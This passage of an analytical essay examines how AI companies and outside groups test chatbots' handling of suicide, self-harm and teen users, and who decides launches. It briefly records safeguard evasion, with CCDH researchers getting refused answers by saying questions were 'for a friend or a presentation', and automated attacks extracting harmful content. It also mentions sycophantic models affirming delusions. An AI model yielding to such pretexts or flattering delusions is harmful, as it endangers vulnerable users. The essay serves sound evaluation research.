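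Later results suggest that the 95% does not apply to long conversations in general. OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that an update had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. If the 50% means that the share of safe responses rose by half, that share was at most 67% before the update. OpenAI had designed these cases to be challenging, but it had also described the October 2025 conversations as challenging.

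### Testing the product around the model

Adding classifiers, a router, alerts and other safeguards doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Transluce found in August 2026 that, apart from banners showing crisis resources, consumer chatbots were not generally safer than the same developers' models on the API. The 34-point gain that Anthropic measured seems to conflict with this finding, but both results could be right because the two tests used different rubrics and Transluce's finding covers several developers.

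Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises researchers to count both harm and needless refusal as failures. Safeguards can also fail in either way, and the two failures often affect different people.

| Safeguard | Cost of a missed case | Cost of a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis classifier | A suicidal user is not shown a crisis line | A novelist sees an unnecessary banner |
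| Router | A distressed user stays with a less careful model | An ordinary user finds the chatbot's manner changed |
| Safety summary | A user's earlier warning signs have no effect on a new chat | A user gets guarded answers because of an old or mistaken note |
| Parental alert | A teenager gets no help, and a parent takes silence as reassurance | A teenager loses privacy, and a parent is frightened |
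| Trusted contact | An adult gets no help from the friend they chose | An adult loses privacy, and the friend is frightened |
| Age prediction | A minor gets the adult chatbot | An adult gets the restricted teenage version |

**Classifiers.** The right balance between missed cases and false alarms depends on what the classifier triggers. Anthropic's classifier checks chats on claude.ai for suicidal thoughts and brings up a banner with helplines. It is also meant to respond when a user is worried about someone else or is writing fiction with significant themes of suicide. That will produce many unnecessary banners, but each takes only a moment of the user's attention. OpenAI also has classifiers that block replies. A mistaken block could leave a person in distress without an answer, so a company needs stronger evidence before blocking than before showing a banner, and needs to measure accuracy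 separately for each use.

**Routing.** OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* said the company would send some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. In the company's tests, such models followed safety guidelines more consistently. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that routing happens message by message and that any switch between models is temporary.

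Switching between models during a conversation creates problems that testing either model alone would miss. The reasoning model takes over a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies, so it faces the same difficulty as a model in a prefilling test. If the user's next message is a calm "thanks", the router may return them to the first model while they are still in danger. Testers therefore need to keep the router on and use conversations in which the user's distress rises, falls and returns.

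OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026 to carry warning signs from one chat to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about earlier context that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. ChatGPT can then use the note when a later request raises a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note, how much past context to consider and for how long. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they may do little for someone who is slowly becoming dependent on the chatbot.

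In tests spanning several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting scores, so readers cannot tell how many failures remain.

The company also rated the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. These averages can hide serious errors, since the accuracy score would be almost the same if a sixth of the notes scored 1 and the rest scored 5. The ratings also cover only notes that the system wrote, so they can't show whether it failed to record a warning sign.

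OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries. This is reassuring for most people, but it is weaker evidence about someone who has recovered from a crisis, or whose short story the system mistook for a confession. OpenAI could test those cases separately by planting outdated and false notes and checking how much they change later answers.

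**Alerts and trusted contacts.** The Youth AI Safety Institute tested parental alerts on more than a dozen accounts and got none. The test was small but informative. If each account had had a one in five chance of triggering an alert, the chance of getting none from 13 accounts would have been only about 5.5%. The accounts may have shared a fault that one repair could fix, but OpenAI could have found such a fault with the same simple test.

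In February 2026 OpenAI announced a similar feature for adults, who could choose a trusted contact to be notified when the user might need support. Because the user agrees in advance, a false alarm is a smaller breach of privacy than for a teenager whose parent set up the alerts. But someone who has withdrawn from other people may have nobody to choose, and tests on volunteers who already have a contact would not reveal this problem.

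**Age prediction.** Suppose, using invented rates, that 10% of a million users are under 18 and the software flags 90% of them, along with 5% of adults. It would flag 90,000 minors, miss 10,000 and put 45,000 adults in the teenage version, so a third of the people it flagged would be adults. Misplacing fewer adults would usually mean missing more minors. False alarms are a bigger problem for Anthropic because it allows only adults on claude.ai and closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors. Its classifiers flag users who say they are under 18, and the company has been developing one that looks for subtler signs.

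### Does a detected signal lead to action?

Adam Raine's parents allege a failure that none of these accuracy figures would measure. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes their complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. According to the complaint, the last image he uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

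OpenAI has denied the family's allegations and argues that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam to seek help. The complaint attributes the zero score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which the company offers to developers, so the score may not match what ChatGPT's own safeguards registered at the time.

If the allegations are accurate, the image score was a serious error, but the earlier flags matter more. Because a classifier will sometimes miss an image, a safeguard that depended on recognising the final image, after months of warnings, would have been badly designed.

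A company can test for this before launch by running a simulated crisis on a test account over several weeks and recording what each safeguard does. It then repeats the run with the score of the most alarming message set to zero. If the system no longer acts, it depends too heavily on a single detection. The company should also replace a few very high scores with many moderate ones, to see whether repeated moderate warnings together lead the system to act.

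For each planted signal, testers need to record whether the model's reply changed, whether a person reviewed the case and whether any alert reached its recipient. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that some flagged cases can be dismissed or given lower priority as low risk, and that the company may contact other people in sensitive cases. Either decision could be right, but testers who count only flags would not know which was made. Small losses also add up. If an alert depends on four steps that each work 90% of the time, it will arrive in about 66% of cases.

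The same rules have to run on ordinary accounts, including those of nurses, novelists and people who talk openly about a past crisis. If a rule based on repeated flags picked out one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, reviewers would have 90,000 accounts to check each week. At an assumed ten minutes per account, that would take about 375 full-time reviewers, which a company of OpenAI's size could afford. They would also have to work quickly, since an alert that arrives the next morning may be too late.

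## Using tests made outside the company

In most of the tests described so far, the company chose the conversations, set the pass mark and ran the grader. Outsiders may judge the same reply differently. Suppose a user hints ambiguously at suicide, and the chatbot offers sympathy but never asks what they meant. The reply contains nothing disallowed, so it would probably pass OpenAI's not_unsafe measure. *VERA-MH*, a benchmark for suicide risk (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), puts a failure to clarify in its worst category, "High Potential for Harm".

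Outside testers don't have a launch date to meet, but most have interests of their own. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) campaigns for regulation, and Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, sells mental health care that includes its own AI. Testers who use the product as ordinary users do can also find faults that a test of the model alone would miss, such as an alert that never arrives.

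Outside testers usually get a new version on the same day as everyone else. They have to invent conversations because the company holds the real ones, and they can't see which model or filter produced a reply.

### Single questions about suicide

In August 2025 Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues published a test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Well Responding to Low and High Risk Suicide Questions* (2025), clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, and the researchers asked each chatbot every question 100 times.

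None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest-risk group. In the next group down, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini was also the most likely to refuse harmless questions, including requests for statistics.

The test measures whether a chatbot answers directly, not whether its reply would help the user. A flat refusal of a risky question looks like a success, even if it leaves the user without support. The test is therefore useful for finding questions that a chatbot should have refused but answered, but it is a poor way to choose the best chatbot for someone in distress.

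### Accounts posing as 13-year-olds

CCDH's *Fake Friend* (2025) tested ChatGPT through three free accounts, each with the user's age given as 13. One persona was suicidal, one was fixated on losing weight and one was curious about alcohol and drugs. The researchers sent 20 prepared prompts from each account, and all three received harmful advice, two of them within two minutes. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers could get an answer by saying that the question was for a friend or a presentation.

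They then sent all 60 prompts to GPT-4o through the API, 20 times each, and labelled the replies by hand. They judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful. This part of the test is weak evidence of how ChatGPT treats a user it knows to be 13, because an API request doesn't include a registered age. The sample is also effectively smaller than 1,200. If the 20 replies to each prompt were all alike, the researchers would have only 60 independent results, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

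OpenAI's own figures are much lower. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 failed at most 19.5% of the cases in either of OpenAI's self-harm tests. The change of model probably doesn't explain the gap. In a follow-up published that October, CCDH sent 120 prompts each to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. It judged 63 of GPT-5's replies harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

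Differences in subject matter may explain most of the gap between the two failure rates. Two thirds of CCDH's original prompts concerned eating disorders or substance abuse, which OpenAI's self-harm tests don't cover. If the model failed 19.5% of the remaining third, which concerned self-harm, to match the rate in OpenAI's tests, it would have had to fail about 70% of the other prompts to reach 53% overall. That is plausible, since a model may treat a question about getting drunk as acceptable from an adult, and an API request doesn't identify the user as a child unless the prompt includes that information.

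The two organisations also define failure differently. CCDH counted as a failure any answer that could result in injury or unsafe behaviour, whether or not it broke OpenAI's content policy. According to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026), ChatGPT typically warned CCDH's researchers against risky activity before giving them detailed plans.

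OpenAI's score may well be accurate for its own cases, but CCDH's result is more useful to a parent who wants to know what a determined 13-year-old could have got out of ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI could find out how much of the gap between the two results comes from the prompts by running CCDH's 60 published prompts through its own grader.

### What longer conversations reveal

Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm lab spent four months testing chatbots as sources of emotional support for teenagers (Klein, 2025, *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*). In short exchanges, the chatbots often gave appropriate, scripted replies to clear signs of trouble. *AI Risk Assessment* (Common Sense Media, 2025) reports that in longer conversations they missed scattered hints of trouble, became distracted and applied their safeguards less reliably.

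This agrees with what OpenAI and Anthropic have reported about their own models. But a later team could not use the assessment's description of the decline, "degraded dramatically", to tell how much a new version had improved, because it doesn't give a rate.

Sending distressed teenagers to a specialist app may not make them safer. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) reports that five therapy apps were frequently no safer than general chatbots, based on more than 3,100 exchanges between researchers and the apps, covering 13 conditions.

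VERA-MH makes long conversations easier to score. A language model plays one of 100 personas, of whom 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The no-risk personas show whether a chatbot raises the alarm needlessly. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona, each with up to 30 turns.

A second model then grades each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. It checks whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and kept to the limits of an AI. Within each area, it starts with the most serious faults and stops at the first one it finds, so a developer can see what went wrong.

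*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of this method on 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated grader's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. The three clinicians' ratings appear much more consistent than those of OpenAI's clinicians, whose published agreement was not corrected for chance. Narrow questions and training the raters together probably help.

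However, all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and they gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. The results are good evidence that people can apply the rubric consistently, but weaker evidence that a high-scoring chatbot will do well with real users.

Spring Health has also tested its own AI on the benchmark. Mathew reports in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that it first scored 76 out of 100, better than general-purpose models, and reached 82 after the company changed its protocols in response to the results. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but it isn't independent evidence of safety, because the company helped write the test, adjusted its product to do better on it and reported its own score. Other developers could tune their models in the same way, because the test's personas are public.

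Another benchmark comes from Mpathic, a company that leading AI developers pay for advice on high-risk conversations. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and that Mpathic tested six models with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, while GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies.

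All six did worse in Mpathic's separate test on eating disorders, where users might present the problem as discipline or fitness. GPT-5.6 Sol also did worst on eating disorders among the three under-18 categories discussed earlier. The same weakness appeared under two quite different methods, so it is harder to dismiss as a quirk of either.

### ChatGPT Health and the product around the model

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool for health questions. The next month, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine published a safety evaluation of the tool, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes as the first independent one. Medical Economics reports that in 52% of emergencies the tool recommended less urgent care than three physicians had agreed was necessary.

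Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, showed how fragile that figure is. The figure comes from 64 replies to variants of four cases, two about asthma and two about a complication of diabetes. The researchers tested six other models on the basic version of each case. In the original exam-like format, the models gave insufficiently urgent advice 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter.

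In every free-text failure, the chatbot advised the patient to be seen the same day, often telling them to go to the emergency department if a certain sign appeared. Graders had to assign that advice to one of four categories, and they chose the second most urgent. Mental health tests could go wrong in the same way. A chatbot may be right to begin by asking whether the user is safe, but a test that ends after one reply could count this as a failure to act.

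The Icahn researchers' other finding, about crisis-line referrals, matters more for vulnerable users. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis-line banner when someone describes thoughts of self-harm. According to Fox News' *ChatGPT could miss your serious medical emergency, new study suggests*, the tool sometimes referred users to the line in lower-risk scenarios and failed to do so when a person discussed suicidal thoughts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models through the API, not the product, so their criticism doesn't affect this finding.

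*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) compared products and APIs directly. In 420 conversations in English and French, an automated attacker tried to extract harmful content, including content that could lead a child to self-harm. The attacks succeeded 62% of the time on Gemini's API and 67% in its app. They succeeded only 5% of the time in Meta AI's app, because a classifier blocked requests before the model could answer. Meta AI's app is a clear exception to Transluce's finding that consumer apps were not generally safer than their underlying models.

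For ChatGPT, the rate was 62% through the API and 38% in the app. The app's safeguards may explain the lower rate, but so may the model, because the app mostly used a smaller one than the researchers had tested through the API. The researchers could not separate the two effects, though OpenAI could easily have done so.

Steel and colleagues chose not to measure needless refusals, arguing that competition already discourages excessive caution. I doubt this holds for suicidal users. If a classifier blocks their request at a bad moment, they may stop asking for help, and the company may never learn why.

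### Are the companies' objections fair?

Companies often respond to an outside test by saying they have since updated the product. Meta said Common Sense Media had tested its chatbot before recent changes, according to Dupré's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*. OpenAI said that CCDH's follow-up did not reflect improvements made in early October 2025, and that the API lacked some of ChatGPT's safeguards.

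| Test | Versions tested | Later tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAND-led study | Models older than GPT-5 | No known repeat |
| CCDH | GPT-4o | CCDH tested GPT-5 in 2025 |
| Common Sense Media | ChatGPT-5, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta AI | Its Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens in 2026 |
| VERA-MH | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Grok 4 | No known repeat on newer models |
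| Mpathic | Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | No known repeat |
| ChatGPT Health study | The product in early 2026 | Six other models by API; no known repeat on the product |
| Steel and colleagues | GPT-5.3-chat by API; mostly GPT-5.3-mini in the app; Claude, Gemini and Meta AI | A newer Gemini model did no better |

The companies have a point, since none of these tests covers GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2, and nobody should quote CCDH's 53% as a fact about ChatGPT today. But a newer model is not always safer, as OpenAI's own self-harm scores for GPT-5.5 showed. A company that believes it has fixed a problem can afford to rerun the published test and release the result. Belli and colleagues estimate that evaluating one provider's model with VERA-MH costs about $220.

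CCDH's tests can show whether a safeguard works when someone needs it, although companies can also object that the prompts are unrealistic. OpenAI chooses difficult conversations for its own tests for much the same reason. CCDH's results cannot show how often teenagers receive harmful advice, because few teenagers will work through 20 prepared questions about self-harm in one sitting. The researchers' pretexts may still be realistic. OpenAI has argued in court that Adam Raine bypassed its safety measures, and if he did, at least one vulnerable teenager behaved somewhat like CCDH's researchers.

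The lack of account history is a more serious problem, and it could distort the results in either direction. A new account has no safety summaries and provides little data for age prediction, so the product might look less safe than it is. But the product might also look safer than it is, because the model doesn't have months of shared grievances or affection to build on. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping accounts active for several months. The company could also give them test accounts with invented histories, which would save time and expose no real user's conversations.

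### Bringing outsiders in before launch

Outsiders who find a fault after launch may struggle to get an answer. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers reported 20 harmful replies from GPT-5 and received one response, which did not address the fault. Companies can consult outsiders before launch in several ways.

Clinician panels can write ideal replies, improve a rubric and rate a candidate model's answers. Their advice affects the details of a release, but the company normally chooses what they see and which results to publish, as OpenAI did in October 2025. A panel would be more useful to outsiders if its members could publish their own summary, including any disagreements, after removing users' private information.

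An expert council is better suited to broader questions, such as whether a company should build a feature at all. In October 2025 OpenAI named eight specialists to its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI and said it remained responsible for its own decisions. Council members can warn that a product may encourage dependence, but without test results and regular access to new versions they can't tell whether a particular update is safe. Advisers reportedly objected to OpenAI's plans for sexual content for adults, but they had no veto. Their main leverage is that they could embarrass the company by objecting publicly or resigning, though a strict confidentiality agreement could weaken that leverage.

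AI companies can hire outside evaluators such as Mpathic to do the testing. Assuming each of Mpathic's 300 role plays takes a clinician half an hour, ten clinicians could test a candidate chatbot in about two working days. However, an evaluator that depends on AI companies for work is less independent, because it has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

It also matters whether outside testers can publish their findings without the company's approval. When METR evaluated GPT-5 for dangerous capabilities in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. A company can reasonably remove security details or private data, but if it must approve the whole text, it can also suppress an unwelcome conclusion.

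No major developer appears to have given a clinician panel, expert council or contracted evaluator the power to stop a consumer release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt one, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance. A company could give an outside test real influence while keeping the final decision by agreeing on the rubric and pass mark before the evaluator sees the model, treating a failure as launch-blocking, and letting the evaluator publish the result even if the company launches anyway.

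## Deciding whether the results are good enough to launch

Outside testers cannot stop a consumer release, so people inside the company decide whether to launch, often based on mixed results. If a new version responds better to suicidal users than the previous one did but worse to lonely teenagers, they have to decide whether that is acceptable.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Two formal bodies rank above the OpenAI staff who probably approve most routine updates. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several departments, only recommends safeguards to the company's leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the resulting decisions. A chart by OpenAI (2025) also lists a "DSB", presumably the Deployment Safety Board that the company set up with Microsoft. Its role in chatbot updates is unclear.

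The Safety Advisory Group deals with catastrophic risks, so a poor score on self-harm does not have to be referred to it. The Safety and Security Committee has a wider remit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said the effects of AI models on people's mental health need to "be addressed from a safety standpoint" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He said the committee could ask the company to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place, but would not say whether it had ever done so. In later testimony cited by Not For Private Gain, he mentioned two formal requests, but it is unclear whether either concerned mental health.

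In October 2025 these powers became part of an agreement with California and Delaware. OpenAI needed the two states' attorneys general not to object to its plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public mission as well as shareholders. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release, as they would for a chatbot dangerous only to vulnerable users. The memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions. On these matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

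The chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he may attend all the company's board meetings. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year at least one other director must also serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority. A San Francisco court would settle disputes over the memorandum.

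This is a strong formal veto, but the committee had only four members when O'Brien described it, and OpenAI changes its chatbot every month or two. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has often criticised OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff. Without staff, the committee will depend on OpenAI to point out which releases deserve attention.

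The memorandum's promise about vulnerable users is much weaker. OpenAI promises only that it "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", and almost any safety feature would satisfy that promise.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI had called them "an aspirational north star" and applied them to training runs. For public release, the company's stated concerns are misuse and misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions. A chatbot that goes along with a delusion because it has learned to be agreeable doesn't clearly fit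 either category, so these reviews probably don't examine mental-health results closely.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's chief executive has a more explicit role. Under the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards against a dangerous capability were adequate. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic tests how every new model handles self-harm, but it does not appear to have published who decides whether a score is good enough.

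Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework left the equivalent decision to internal councils. If a model had reached a critical threshold, they had to find its safety case adequate before general release. Google has a separate process for ordinary content. Its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes tests that people outside the development team run to inform release decisions, under policies that forbid content promoting suicide. Keeping the testers separate from the developers is useful because a team that has spent months on a model is poorly placed to judge it. But the tests cover forbidden content and might not detect a user's growing dependence on the chatbot.

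According to TensorFeed, Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate framework to comply with California's law, but Google has not. Those frameworks cover catastrophic risks, so they don't specify who reviews a self-harm score.

| Decision-maker | Power | Does it review mental-health results? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's product and safety staff | Test new versions and probably approve routine updates | Yes |
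| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards to leadership | Not known to; its remit is catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Within its remit, according to its chair |
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Advises | Discusses features; has no veto |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 rules) | Decided whether safeguards were adequate | Not under that policy |
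| Google DeepMind's councils (2025 rules) | Approved safety cases | Not under that framework; a separate process covers content promoting suicide |

### Three bars that can disagree

Companies could use any of three standards to decide whether to launch. A relative bar requires the new model to be no worse than the one it replaces. A fixed bar requires a minimum score or, equivalently, a maximum failure rate. A harm limit caps the number of harmful replies the company expects the product to give, which depends on how many people use it and how often it fails.

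Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a month with people at risk and fails in 2.0% of them, or 20,000. A new model fails in only 1.5%, but use grows by half, so it fails in 22,500 of 1.5 million conversations. The new model easily clears the relative bar, but it misses a fixed bar of 1% and exceeds a harm limit of 20,000 failures a month. The table gives three other invented cases.

| Case | Failure rate | At-risk conversations | Failures | No worse than before? | At most 1%? | At most 20,000? |
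| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better model, growing use | 2.0% → 1.5% | 1 million → 1.5 million | 20,000 → 22,500 | Yes | No | No |
| Good model gets worse | 0.5% → 0.9% | 1 million → 1 million | 5,000 → 9,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Good model, rapid growth | 1.2% → 0.9% | 1 million → 3 million | 12,000 → 27,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poor model, small product | 3.0% → 4.0% | 100,000 → 100,000 | 3,000 → 4,000 | No | No | Yes |

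Whether the company in the first row should release its new model depends on why use is growing. If the extra people would have come anyway, the old model would have failed 30,000 times, and releasing the new one prevents 7,500 failures. If they come only because the new model is more appealing, the release adds 2,500 failures. In that case, the release increases failures only if use grows by more than a third, since 2.0 ÷ 1.5 is about 1.33. The overall effect also depends on what the new users would otherwise have done, since some might have confided in a worse chatbot, or in a friend.

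A harm limit therefore works badly as the only test for an update, because it can block an improvement. It works better as a warning that the product has outgrown its safeguards and that the company needs to spend more on them. The limit also needs to weight failures by severity. A company that counts leaving out a crisis line the same as encouraging a suicide attempt could accept a few more responses that encourage an attempt in exchange for many fewer that leave out a crisis line.

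The relative bar is easy to apply, which is probably why system cards rely on it so heavily, but it allows performance to decline slowly over several updates. If two models each score about 95% on 1,000 cases, a gap of less than roughly 1.9 points could be due to chance. Five updates in a row could each lose 1.8 points without any single drop being statistically significant, and the score would fall from 95% to 86%. A company can avoid this by comparing each candidate with the best earlier version as well as the latest, and by requiring evidence that any decline is small. The lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that a decline is small, especially when the test has few cases.

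A fixed bar stops that drift, but 95% means little unless the test stays the same. OpenAI replaces its test cases when scores get too high, so a score that would have been excellent on last year's test may be poor on this year's. The company would need to keep one set of cases unchanged for the bar and use newer ones to look for faults. OpenAI's August 2026 system card refers to "our safety bar" but gives no figure for it alongside the results.

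### Launches that failed the relative bar

That August card shows how OpenAI handled a conflict in its evidence. In simulated, deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, against 0.967 for the June model it replaced. This means the share of replies that broke the policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. If the mistakes were random, the chance of at least one in a ten-reply conversation would have risen from 28% to 65%.

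OpenAI acknowledged that the drop was statistically significant but launched anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

A trial with real users is better evidence in principle, but only if it is large. Suppose the old model mishandles 2% of conversations with suicidal users and the new one 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a company needs about 3,800 such conversations with each model. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its users have such conversations in a given week. If each of them has one, the trial needs about 2.5 million users in each group for a week. OpenAI could easily run a trial of that size, but it did not give the size of this one in its explanation, so readers cannot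 check the most important part of its case.

OpenAI had reasons to launch the new model, which made about 60% fewer factual errors on the company's difficult prompts and scored 15.6 points higher than the original GPT-5.5 Instant on a benchmark of health questions from clinicians. The new model also did better on self-harm than the May version, which had scored 0.852. But the June version was already in use and was safer than the new model on this test, so OpenAI could have investigated the discrepancy before launching it without leaving suicidal users worse off.

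A larger drop followed in October, when OpenAI replaced the model for free users with GPT-6 Luna. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), reports that Luna scored 0.734 for emotional reliance among under-18s, down from its predecessor's 0.927. The failure rate on those difficult cases therefore rose from about 7% to 27%. This decline is worrying because the free version is probably the one most teenagers use. Safeguards outside the model, such as break reminders, may have made up for part of it, but a break reminder doesn't correct a reply that encourages dependence.

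Some new models do better than the old one in one safety category and worse in another. When OpenAI tested GPT-Live-1, a voice model, against its older voice system, the self-harm score rose from 0.89 to 0.96 while the emotional reliance score fell from 0.88 to 0.82. A rule that a new model must at least match the old one in every category would have kept the older system, even though it responded worse to conversations about self-harm. An average over all the categories would hide the decline in emotional reliance. It seems reasonable to accept a small decline in one category for a large improvement in a more dangerous one, if the company decides beforehand how large a decline it will accept.

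### Launching with known faults or waiting

The best argument for launching an imperfect model is that the old one may be worse. In the example above, with a million at-risk conversations a month and no growth, each month of delay would lead to 5,000 avoidable failures. If a company needs two more months to cut the failure rate from 1.5% to 1.0%, it could release the 1.5% model now and the better one when it is ready. Waiting makes sense if the new model is worse in some important way, or if the company is likely to lose interest in the remaining faults after launch.

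Companies also argue that they learn from real use, because users write things that no tester would think of and some product faults appear only on ordinary accounts. They are right, but this justifies a small trial better than a full launch, and deployment simulations can supply some of the same lessons without risk to users. People in crisis have not agreed to help a company find its faults. A company will also learn least about the harms that are hardest to see. When a person withdraws from their friends over six months, there is no obvious error for a monitoring team to find, and the family may discover what happened only after a death.

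Needless refusals are also a problem, but OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra showed that a model can become safer while refusing less. This weakens the claim that a company must choose between a dangerous model and a useless one, though building a model that is both safe and useful may take longer.

The main argument for waiting is that a company can still release a delayed model but cannot undo a death. Commercial pressure favours launching, because the people deciding will see the cost of a delay in next month's figures, while the harm from a launch may take years to establish in court. A rule that slightly favours waiting may therefore correct a bias towards launching.

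The case for launching seems strong when an update improves on the old model in every serious category, even if many faults remain. It is much weaker for a new feature, such as an erotic chatbot or a more lifelike voice, because users aren't exposed to an older, more dangerous version of it while they wait. A delay mostly deprives them of convenience or enjoyment.

### Stages, age limits and written criteria

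A company can release a model to some users before others. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in phases because it was uncertain how the model's cyber abilities might be used. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced that the model would go first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Stages like these are sensible for cybersecurity, but they reveal little about a model's effects on mental health, because staff at a software company mostly use a model for work and a few days is too short to see anyone become dependent on it.

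A better design for vulnerable users would start by releasing the new version to a random 1% of accounts. With 900 million weekly users, that is nine million people, of whom about 13,500 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. If the new version mishandled 3% of their conversations instead of 2%, the trial would cause about 135 extra bad replies that week, compared with about 13,500 in a full launch. The company would have to decide in advance what result would stop the rollout, or the trial might only delay the full launch.

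Age limits let a company release something to adults that it considers unsuitable for minors. How well they protect minors depends on how accurately the company detects users' ages and how safe the restricted version is. In October 2026, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after the product failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Age limits also don't protect vulnerable adults, such as a 35-year-old who is manic.

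Launch-blocking criteria are most useful if the company writes them before it sees the results. After months of work and with a date announced, almost any score can look acceptable. OpenAI already does something like this for alignment, with a "blocking" evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it. For mental health, a written criterion could specify:

- the test, the number of cases and the version of the grader;
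- the highest acceptable failure rate for each kind of harm, including the statistical margin;
- the largest acceptable decline from the best earlier model;
- a maximum rate of needless refusals;
- who may approve an exception, and when they must publish their reasons.

The provision for exceptions matters because no set of numbers will cover every case. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have launched GPT-5.6 Sol in August, but a named person would have had to explain why the user trial outweighed the failed test. Governments have not filled this gap either. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies gaps in AI regulation, including in defining acceptable risk, requiring safety evidence before release and having the power to stop a model.

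### Sexual content for verified adults

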